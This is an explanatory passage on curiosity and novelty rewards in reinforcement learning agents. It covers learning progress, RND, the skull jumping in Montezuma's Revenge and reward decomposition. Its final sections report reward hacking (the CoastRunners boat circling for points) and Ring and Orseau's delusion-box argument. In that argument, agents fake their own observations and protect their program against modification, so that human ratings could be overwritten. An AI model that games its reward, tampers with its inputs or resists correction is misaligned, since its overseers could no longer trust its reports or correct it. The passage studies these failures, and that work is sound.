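An agent that has visited the corridor once can expect a reward of 2 for going back. If it has visited ten times by the following week, it can expect only about 0.004 and will probably go somewhere else. Both choices are correct under the same reward formula, and the corridor hasn't changed.

As at the fork in the maze, an observer needs to know the agent's history, which here means the state of its forward model. Oudeyer and colleagues call the places that currently offer the most progress "progress niches". They stress that a niche depends on the robot's body, how it learns and what it has learned so far, as well as on the environment.

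The relevant state of the robot on the play mat is its set of regions and the list of errors for each. From these, an observer could work out which region the robot would favour next, unless it acted at random. They couldn't predict the rest of the day's activities in the same way, because every action adds an error to a list and may change the next choice.

### Saving copies of a changing agent

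Prediction-error curiosity has the same effect on predictability, because errors shrink as the forward model learns. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained two simulated robots at DeepMind with this reward and no task. One was an arm with two cubes in a bin, and the other was a humanoid with 20 joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, and the researchers describe one run of each:

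| Episodes (approx.) | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes, then pushes them up the sloping sides of the bin | Learns to stay upright, then stumbles back and forth |
| 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and starts lifting it | |
| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts a cube without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backwards, sits down |
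| 55,000 | | Walks again, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, now with bent knees or stretches |
| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | |

Each of the arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds, so the whole run covers about 23 days of simulated time. The arm was lifting a cube on day 6 and carrying cubes out of the workspace by day 10. Groth and colleagues explain in a summary of the study that lifting earns less reward as the arm repeats it, so training moves the policy towards something that earns more, and the new behaviour overwrites the old one.

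The arm's preference for the red cube is harder to predict. The cubes were the same size, and the reward formula didn't distinguish between them. Groth and colleagues suggest that once the arm had lifted the red cube, the forward model made new errors in predicting its height, which made the arm more likely to keep handling it. If so, the preference may depend on which cube the arm happened to lift first. The arm should then sometimes prefer the blue cube in other runs, but a single run can't test this.

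The researchers saved a copy of the policy, called a snapshot, every 100 episodes. They later ran each snapshot 20 times and scored how well it performed set tasks, such as reaching for a cube or lifting it. Snapshots are useful for debugging because, unlike a video, they let debuggers repeat an old behaviour under controlled conditions. Debuggers can also find when the behaviour began, to within about 100 episodes, and compare the policies just before and after.

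Snapshots can also preserve skills that the agent later loses. Groth and colleagues trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five randomly chosen snapshots as fixed skills. Snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 helped about as much as hand-designed rewards for reaching for the cube and moving it.

The scores only covered behaviours that the researchers had thought to measure. A score for lifting won't show that the arm has started balancing cubes on their corners, so someone still has to run the snapshots and watch the arm.

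A copy of the policy also isn't enough to explain why a behaviour was rewarded, because the reward came from the forward model at the time. With saved copies of that model too, someone could calculate how much reward lifting the red cube earned before and after the arm began to prefer it. A single copy of the model still wouldn't be enough to reconstruct the rewards used in training, because the policy learned from a store of 50,000 short recordings, which received their rewards in batches of 64 as the forward model changed. The rewards in a full store therefore came from about 780 successive versions of the model. The stored rewards themselves would be the most exact record.

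### Learning progress in a neural network

Keeping a list of errors for each region is practical with five action settings and three sensors, but much harder with camera images. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces the lists with a second neural network. The reward is

i = g(x, a) − log(current error)

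The current error is the forward model's mean squared error on the latest observation. The second network, g, takes the situation x and the action a as input and estimates the logarithm of the error the previous version of the forward model would have made.

If the forward model updates after every visit to the corridor and halves its error each time, the formula with the logarithm gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for every visit. Under the unsmoothed formula in the table, the reward halves with each visit. The agent with the logarithm therefore has more reason to keep visiting until the error stops halving, so two agents "rewarded for learning progress" can lose interest in the corridor at different times.

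Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that each is zero only when the other is. This sets only a minimum for the reward, so an observation with less information gain could still earn a larger reward. The proof therefore doesn't show that reward always rises with information gain, although they describe the relationship as monotone.

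They tested the method in a 3D maze with 2,176 states, averaging over 10 runs. The agent reached 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing replaced its view with a random photograph. Both were the best results in the comparison. They also claim the best result without noise, but their figures work out to about 1,269 states, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached by a method that rewards observations far from anything in memory.

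In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's intrinsic reward fell gradually as it ran out of new things to learn, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when it entered a part of the game it had never seen. Plotting this reward is an easy way to monitor such an agent. A long decline suggests that its current behaviour may not last, and a sudden rise shows when to look for new behaviour.

### When the agent's view of the world changes

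In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied agents that moved around grids containing walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. One type of agent received its exact position and direction. The other, based on a system called Dreamer, received images and learned its own way to encode them as it explored.

With exact positions, agents rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but they often slid off the ice into the lava. Agents rewarded for empowerment stayed where they started and never died. Agents rewarded for the sum of the two made more discoveries per death, because they explored most of the grid but avoided places they had found they couldn't control.

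Learned codes caused a new problem for agents rewarded for novelty. Their reward depended on how rarely a code had occurred, but the codes kept changing during training, so a familiar view could count as new. These agents had the least varied observations and actions of all. An observer would see such an agent go back and forth between the same few places, and would need to look at its codes to explain why, because nothing in the grid was new.

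Dreamer agents rewarded for information gain kept watching walls that moved at random. This seems to contradict the theory, since information gain should fade once an agent knows how random something is. The explanation may lie in how the researchers calculated it:

i = KL(code after seeing the result ‖ code predicted beforehand)

Suppose a wall is equally likely to appear in any of eight places, and the agent has learned this perfectly. Each time the agent sees where the wall is, the formula gives the same 2.08 nats that surprise gave for the television with eight channels. The formula measures what the agent learns about where the wall is now, even when the agent learns nothing more about how walls move. To predict what an agent will do, we need the reward formula in its code, because the reward's name can be misleading.

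### Working back from behaviour to a drive

When we don't know an agent's reward, we can calculate several candidates from its behaviour and see which fits best. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. In their study, 26 children and 24 adults played *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft*, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers calculated each player's information gain, empowerment and entropy, which here measures the variety of states a player visited.

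Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety (entropy) may be a better guide early in exploration, and control (empowerment) later.

This doesn't show that the players were motivated by variety or control. The researchers counted the items a player was carrying as part of the state, so making a new tool also created a new state. Good players would therefore tend to have high entropy whatever their motives were. The sample was also small, and most of the players had video game experience.

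The study also included trained agents, which are a useful check because their rewards are known. One type was trained to maximise entropy, yet it had lower entropy than the other trained agents, including those rewarded for achievements. Anyone who inferred its reward from its highest score would have been wrong. The mismatch arose possibly because its reward measured variety in an abstract representation of the game, while the researchers used their own simplified list of states. Agents with a reward inspired by information gain had higher information gain than those rewarded for achievements, as their reward would suggest.

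Lidayan and colleagues didn't test learning progress as a candidate. A more direct way to tell it apart from prediction error would be to offer a choice where the two rewards favour different options. After four visits to the corridor and the screen, an agent rewarded for prediction error should go to the screen, while one rewarded for learning progress should return to the corridor. Researchers could find such choices for a robot by calculating both rewards from saved copies of its forward model, but for a child they would first have to estimate what the child already knows.

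## A game player that jumps over skulls for no points

The skull-jumping agent's drives in *Montezuma's Revenge* are easier to study than those of a child at play, because its designers wrote both of its rewards. The agent learns from the game's points and from a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND), and it estimates the future value of each separately. We can therefore ask how much each reward contributes to a strange move.

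### Copying a random network

RND measures how unfamiliar a screen is by how badly one neural network copies another. Burda and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Before training, they create a network f, the target, with random weights that never change. It turns any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same ones.
2. They create a second network, f̂, the predictor, which has to learn to produce the same numbers.
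3. After every action, both networks process the new screen s′, and the agent receives the bonus i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².
4. The predictor then trains on a sample of the recent screens, which reduces its error on them and on similar ones.

If the predictor learned to copy the target on every screen, the bonus would disappear even in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error was high when the predictor had seen few examples of the digit and fell with more examples, so training on zeros alone hadn't taught the predictor to copy the target on every image.

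RND also changes what the network has to predict. At a doorway with sticky actions, a forward model can't predict which room will appear. The RND predictor receives the screen that did appear and only has to reproduce the target's output for it, which involves no chance. Once both rooms are familiar, the error is small whichever one appears, so going back and forth between them earns the agent little intrinsic reward.

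RND agents got stuck in the tests by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, where the noise kept producing new pictures. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post by the RND team, therefore overstates the case when it describes RND as immune to the noisy-television problem. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), RND did about as well in *Montezuma's Revenge* as a bonus that estimates visit counts, but it fell behind when the researchers made sticky actions more frequent.

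*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the networks are infinitely wide and trained to completion, half the squared error has the same distribution as the variance among several networks trained separately on the same data. The bonus is therefore high where such networks would disagree. Its size depends on how similar the new screen is to the training screens. In the simplest case, with one training screen and a single measure of similarity c between 0 and 1, the paper's formula makes the expected error proportional to 1 − c². A screen with c = 0.9 then earns 19% of the bonus for a completely dissimilar one, and an exact repeat earns nothing.

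In this idealised case, a single visit makes a screen familiar. A real predictor trains only briefly on each batch of screens, so the number of visits matters too. A situation can therefore stay novel because the agent has rarely been in it or because it looks slightly different each time.

### Skulls, lasers and vanishing bridges

Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, according to its own estimate of future points, it moved between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges as well as jumping over skulls. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, where the agent never found any positive reward.

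They did not test their suggestion that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach. One difficulty with it is that every jump gives the predictor another skull screen to learn from, so jumping should gradually become less rewarding.

Another explanation fits the same observations. Skulls move, laser gates switch on and off, and bridges appear and disappear. If a skull and the player can each be in 20 places, together they can produce 400 different pictures, while the player and a still object can produce only 20. The agent may return to these objects because they offer more variety, not because they are dangerous.

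A test should first establish whether novelty causes the jumping. Researchers could make two copies of an agent that already jumps over the skull. They would train the first copy's predictor on recorded jumps until its error on them is as low as on ordinary walking, and give the second copy's predictor the same amount of extra training on safe screens from the same room. Both copies would then keep learning, because a change in the bonus affects the policy only through further training. If novelty is the cause, the first copy should stop jumping sooner.

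To separate danger from variety, the researchers could then edit the game and train new agents with each of four objects:

| Object | If danger keeps it novel | If variety keeps it novel |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and deadly | Agent keeps returning | Agent keeps returning |
| Moving and harmless | Agent loses interest | Agent keeps returning |
| Still and deadly | Agent keeps returning | Agent loses interest |
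| Still and harmless | Agent loses interest | Agent loses interest |

Both explanations could be partly right, so the experiment should measure how long each agent spends near the object, over several runs.

### When a game over isn't the end

The agent's willingness to take risks also depends on how it counts future rewards. Burda and colleagues use the usual episodic method for points, which ignores any earned after a game over, but they include intrinsic rewards from later games in the intrinsic return.

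They explain the choice with a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. Suppose, using invented figures, that playing safe is worth 6 units of future novelty and the secret room is worth 10, but Alice has a 50% chance of dying on the way. If novelty stops counting at game over, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should play safe. If novelty still counts after game over and starting again is worth 4, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she should try it.

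Curious agents still often avoid dying because it makes them replay a familiar opening, but they lose only the time that takes. If the same rule applied to points, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die deliberately and collect it again in the next game.

In tests without task reward, agents with the continuing count found more rooms than those whose count stopped at a game over. The best run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. When the agents also learned from points, the continuing count again led to more rooms, but the average score was similar. These results support the method as a way to explore. They don't show that it causes the skull jumping, because Burda and colleagues did not report how often the agents died or took risks. In their settings, losing one life doesn't end the episode, so even an agent with an episodic count would lose all its future novelty only when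 it lost its last life.

### Two estimates of value

To combine a count that stops with one that continues, the agent's network produces two value estimates:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates future points, and V_I estimates future novelty bonuses. Each has its own discount factor, 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the factor for novelty as well made it worse.

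These discount factors help predict where the agent will look for novelty. Suppose a nearby skull offers a bonus of 0.6, while an unexplored room 300 steps away offers 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, the room is worth 0.49 now, so the agent goes to the skull. A task reward of 10 at the same distance, discounted at 0.999, would be worth 7.4. An agent may therefore travel a long way for points it has learned to expect, but pass up an equally distant new room for a smaller novelty bonus nearby.

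Burda and colleagues expected two estimates to help even when both counts stopped at a game over, but a single estimate did slightly better. They kept two because the two rewards needed different settings. The separate estimates also helped with debugging. OpenAI's post describes a bug that made the count of points continue after a game over, which the team found only because V_E looked "suspiciously periodic". That pattern might have been harder to spot in a combined estimate.

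### Splitting a choice into its rewards

Keeping the rewards separate can also help to explain individual choices. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give an agent a separate Q-value for each type of reward. For a choice between two actions, they subtract one set of values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Here c is a type of reward, such as points or novelty. A positive Δ_c is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. The full list of Δ_c values is called a reward difference explanation.

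RND estimates the value of states rather than actions, but we can calculate the value of an action from a saved game. We try the action, add the reward that follows to the discounted value of the next state, and average over several attempts, because sticky actions make the result vary. We do this separately for points and novelty. The agents in the RND paper were trained with points weighted twice as heavily as novelty, so we need to double the values for points before comparing them with those for novelty.

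The following figures, which are invented, include that weighting:

| Action | Task value | Novelty value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump over the skull | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Walk away | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Difference | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Jumping loses 0.1 of task value and gains 0.6 of novelty value. An observer who knows only the task would think the jump was a mistake, but the agent estimates that jumping has the higher combined value. On these estimates, walking away would be the better choice only if novelty counted for less than a sixth as much. The small loss also fits the observation that the agent starts jumping after it has collected the points it can reliably get, when it has little task value left to lose.

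With only two types of reward, the whole list is easy to read. For longer lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. They add up all the disadvantages of the preferred action, then find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Suppose the advantages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and the disadvantages are 0.65, 0.1 and 0.02. The disadvantages total 0.77, so the explanation includes the advantages of 0.6 and 0.3. To show why both are needed, it also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that 0.6 alone could not outweigh. Here that is the 0.65, so the explanation lists three of the six reasons.

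The method works only if every estimate is based on the same future behaviour. An older algorithm, HRA, trains each estimate as if the agent would pursue that reward alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. One estimate was based on the agent going for some gold next, and another on it going for the treasure. Their total was higher for waiting than for taking the treasure, which would end the episode, so the agent got neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update all the estimates using the action with the highest total value, and prove that the estimates become correct under standard conditions when they are stored in a table. RND's two estimates are also consistent with each other, because both are trained on what the agent goes on to do.

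Juozapaitis and colleagues also examined an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. To their surprise, the rewards for landing and the penalties for crashing hardly influenced its decisions. Almost all the influence came from shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. These rewarded things like flying slowly and getting close to the landing pad. In an HRA agent, they found large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and traced the error to the training process. A similar check applies to RND, whose bonus can't be negative because it is a squared error. A clearly negative V_I would therefore indicate a fault.

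The method's designers did these case studies in small environments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later studies that combine reward decomposition with other explanations. Researchers have also tested reward decomposition on users, for example in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022).

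For RND agents, there is a further complication. A separate policy chooses the actions, and the value estimates only influence how that policy learns. The decomposition therefore shows which action the estimates favour, and the policy may not have caught up. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe an agent that suits the method better, because it usually takes the action with the highest value of

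Q = Q_E + βQ_I

Two separate networks estimate Q_E and Q_I, and both learn the value of the same policy. Badia and colleagues separated them to make training more stable. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, explains that the separation keeps the training signals for the two rewards from interfering with each other. Because such an agent already estimates the two values separately, reward decomposition would need no extra training.

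### Why the skull counts as new

We can infer from a novelty value of 0.6 that the agent expects new screens after the jump, but not what makes them new. We can't find out by reading the target's output, because a random network produced it.

The policy receives four successive screens and can detect movement, but the target and predictor receive only one. The bonus can therefore depend only on what a single screen shows, such as the player in mid-air above the skull, and not directly on the skull's speed or a narrow escape.

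We could narrow this down by editing a saved screen and recalculating the bonus, which requires no further training. If removing the skull greatly reduces the bonus, the skull contributes to the novelty. Moving the skull a few pixels would show whether its exact position matters. But an edited screen may be unlike anything in the training data, so a rise in the bonus would be harder to interpret than a fall.

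Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over the episode in which the agent first picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms, and labelled the spikes:

- Eight came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy.
- Four came when it lost a life.
- Three came when it passed a difficult obstacle.
- The largest came at the end, when it interacted with the torch.

This gives some support to their explanation of the skull jumping, which implies that the bonus should be high near danger. It also suggests that losing a life can earn the agent a bonus. However, the plot covers one episode that the researchers chose for its success, and the agent was escaping enemies on its way somewhere else. A plot of the bonus during repeated jumps over the same skull would be more relevant.

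Such a plot is more useful alongside V_I, because one shows the bonus the agent gets and the other what it expects. For a puzzling move, the combinations suggest different explanations:

| Bonus during the move | V_I after the move, compared with alternatives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent has learned that the move leads to unfamiliar screens |
| Low | High | The novelty comes later, or V_I is out of date |
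| High | Low | The agent has come across something new by chance |
| Low | Low | Novelty probably isn't the reason, so check V_E and random choice |

A single episode can also give a misleading impression of what the bonus favours. *RIDE* (2020) averages the bonus for each type of action in a maze with keys, boxes and locked doors. RND gave an average of 0.0034 for opening a door, modestly more than the 0.0025 it gave for actions such as moving and turning. Within an episode, it often rewarded handling objects less than moving around. A spike when the agent opens a door is therefore weak evidence that the agent is attracted to doors.

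### The keys it doesn't save

The same methods can help locate a failure that Burda and colleagues left unsolved. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must enter a room behind two locked doors, so it has to save two keys and leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately.

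The agent rarely saves keys. Burda and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic reward for saving them is too small to make up for the points it loses. If we compared opening an easy door with walking past it, we would expect V_E to favour opening it and V_I not to favour walking past by enough to outweigh that.

The discount factor is one likely cause. If the locked room is 1,000 steps away, the agent discounts its novelty to about 0.004% of its full value, and points there to 37%. But V_E can't include those points until the agent has reached the room often enough to learn about them. A designer should therefore look for a way to make distant discoveries count, rather than for a source of noise. Raising the discount factor for novelty would do this, but it reduced the score in the earlier tests. We also can't use the decomposition to judge how good an untried plan is, because the agent's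 estimates for it are guesses.

In one long experiment, one run out of ten visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once. So the agent can carry out the necessary actions, but its rewards don't reliably lead it to them.

### Later agents with novelty bonuses

RND's record score in *Montezuma's Revenge* depended on more than its bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and found that an older one, based on estimated visit counts, matched the newer ones. The older bonus reached about 5,000 points in 200 million frames, whereas the main RND experiments ran for nearly 2 billion. The benchmark left out the RND paper's other techniques, so it fairly compares the bonuses but not the complete agents. More recently, Hou and colleagues reported that their learning-progress agent began to do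 well in this game within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. It combines RND with a bonus for screens that are new within the current episode. RND can multiply this bonus by up to five, and the multiplier falls to one as the game becomes familiar. At the start of each episode, a controller uses recent game scores to choose one of 32 combinations of novelty weight and discount factor. To predict what Agent57 will do, an observer therefore needs to know which combination it is using. The controller should choose exploratory settings less often once they stop improving the score, which could reduce behaviour like the skull jumping.

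Other recent agents still use simpler arrangements. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods give the intrinsic reward a fixed, hand-tuned weight. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, uses RND as its standard exploration method and processes the two rewards separately before adding the results.

A willingness to take risks for novelty can also be useful. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back, so it could find the path only by making mistakes and remembering them. When each mistake also carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point, all six types of agent had a success rate of zero without a novelty bonus. With the bonus, the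 two types with the most effective memory succeeded in 55% to 59% of tests, but an agent without memory still almost never did.

NovelD, one of the two bonuses in that study, rewards the agent only when the RND error rises from one screen to the next and the agent hasn't already seen the new screen in that episode. It should give less reward for repeatedly jumping over the same skull. But Malegaonkar and colleagues warn that, with either bonus, the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best for the task.

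A bonus that leads an agent to rare observations may not lead it to informative ones. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so it learns nothing about the machine by watching it. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a bonus based on visit counts, every optimal policy keeps the display on if the agent's rewards cover at least 64 steps. The proof doesn't cover RND, but RND also rewards unfamiliar observations whether or not the agent can learn anything about the world from them.

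## Reward-seeking agents, knowledge-seeking agents and false inputs

An agent can behave as strangely as the skull jumper without any novelty bonus. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* from its score alone. People usually try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

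Points per minute can explain the circling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent hits three targets in each 12-second circle, or 15 a minute, while a boat on the normal route hits 12 a minute. If fires and crashes only slow the agent down, and the 15 already includes those delays, then the agent should circle for as long as the game lasts. We could test this explanation by making the targets take twice as long to reappear. Circling would then earn about half as many points per minute, and an agent trained on that version should race instead.

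This is an example of reward-seeking, which means acting to raise the reward signal whether or not the intended task gets done. The designers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward and notes that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives the agent reward for moving forward along the course and takes back the same amount when it moves backward, apart from a correction for discounting. A boat that circled back to where it started would then gain nothing from the loop.

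OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and inferring a common-sense goal from many similar games. It suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped this agent from going in circles.

### A box that rewrites observations

The boat hit real targets, and the game counted them correctly. An agent with more control over its surroundings could ignore the targets and directly change the score it receives. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called the delusion box.

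The box sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program for the box to run. The world produces an observation, the program turns it into another one, and the agent receives only the result. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out the reward.

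Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. It discards the programs that contradict its history, then takes the action with the highest expected utility over those that remain. No real computer could run these agents, but they are useful to study because we can't blame their behaviour on poor learning or planning. Any difference between them comes from what they are trying to maximise.

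| Agent | Utility | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, in the latest observation | At every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations show that the goal has been reached, otherwise 0 | Once, and half as much for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next observation, otherwise 0 | At every step up to a fixed horizon |
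| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all worlds that fit the history h | Only at a fixed distance in the future |

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible worlds, because each one it rules out makes ρ(h) smaller.

Ring and Orseau conclude that all of these agents except the knowledge-seeker will use the box. They call their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems, although they give proofs where they can.

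### When each agent uses the box

Let P be the probability the reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. We can measure the value of each choice as the average reward per step.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward from trying is therefore at least P, the probability that the box exists.

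An agent that ignores the box gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so ignoring the box is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the lowest value of using it exceeds the highest value of ignoring it:

P > P·r̄ + 1 − P

P(2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. With r̄ = 0.9, this rises to 91%.

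Giving the agent a high reward for honest work may not keep it away from the box, because the formula gives only the latest point at which the agent will switch. The formula assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing, while honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum. Suppose instead that honest work earns r̄ in either kind of world, and that the agent still earns r̄ if its attempt fails. Trying the box is then worth P + (1 − P)r̄, which is more than r̄ for any P above zero unless r̄ is 1, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks there is very unlikely to be one.

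The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself observations in which it has reached the goal. If it can fake these observations in m steps and actually reaching the goal takes n steps, it uses the box by the time P exceeds 2^(m − n). Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if faking takes 2 steps and reaching the goal takes 12, the threshold is 1 in 1,024. If faking takes as long as reaching the goal, the argument doesn't show that the agent will cheat.

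The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show it something simple that it can predict perfectly, such as the same picture forever. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover this option early. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, so learning about a world with prior probability ρ takes about −log₂ ρ errors. If all worlds with a box have a combined prior of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 10 errors to learn that it is in one of them, though finding out exactly which one could take thousands. Once it considers a box more likely than not, it stops looking at the world, because the world could still surprise it.

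The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has little reason to keep using the box, because it can't learn anything from a picture it has programmed the box to show. Using the box could help confirm that a box exists, but it wouldn't reveal which of the many worlds with a box is the real one. Ring and Orseau therefore state that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, which allows for occasional use. This statement applies to an agent that already knows the true world and can pick the best actions for ruling out the others. They expect similar behavior from an agent that is still learning, but they don't prove it.

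To an observer, the reward-seeking agent would look different from the other two agents that use the box. It only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see everything else and respond to it. The other two have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer see what is happening around them.

### What the agents do to survive

An agent using the box can get unlimited utility as long as nobody interferes with it. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and change the agent's own program, and they define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program. They then consider a simplified case where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. They show that the best reward-seeking agent in this case behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it gets a reward of 1 at every step if and only if its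 program is intact.

Once the reward-seeking agent has the delusion box, we therefore no longer need to know its task to predict that it will protect its program. The box also makes the agent harder to correct. The human feedback OpenAI suggested could have helped the boat, but an agent with a delusion box could overwrite a bad rating as easily as a bad score.

The knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything. It still has to stop the environment from modifying it, because a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect this threat to make it "somewhat more timorous". They conclude that this agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. They are judging whether the agent pursues its aim in the real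 world, not whether that aim is good for anyone else.

### When surprise is mistaken for knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed the knowledge-seeking agent further and proved that, for certain horizons, its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. The agent needs no teacher to set its rewards because its only aim is to explore its world. But it chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its observations, which leads to knowledge only if the world is deterministic.

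The reason lies in how the agent predicts an observation e. It averages the predictions of all the worlds it considers possible:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's belief in world ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. If every world is deterministic, ν(e) is always 0 or 1. The agent can then be unsure about e only if e happens in some of its possible worlds and not in others, so seeing the result will rule some of them out. If worlds can be random, ξ(e) can also be low because every world contains the same noise.

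Suppose an agent thinks worlds A and B are equally likely and can choose from three actions to find out more. The figures are averages for the first time it tries each action.

| Action | Result in world A | Result in world B | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Red light | Blue light | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Toss a bent coin | Heads 90% of the time | Heads 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
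| Watch a screen | One of 256 random pictures | One of 256 random pictures | 8 bits | 0 bits |

Orseau's 2011 agent watches the screen, so even an agent that reasons perfectly can have the noisy-television problem, and a better forward model wouldn't necessarily cure it. In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and said that this could be considered a form of self-delusion. Ring and Orseau's argument about the box also treats each possible world as a deterministic program, so it doesn't address this weakness.

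The 2011 agent may fail to seek knowledge even in deterministic worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two environments that the agent can tell apart only by taking one particular action, and show that it may not take that action. Their example depends on the fact that the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than one.

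### Rewarding a change in beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with expected information gain. They called the new agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence and "knowledge-seeking agent". In the example above, KL-KSA presses the button and learns from the light which world it is in. After that, it can learn nothing more from any of the three actions.

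There are two common ways to write its reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

i = entropy(beliefs before) − entropy(beliefs after)

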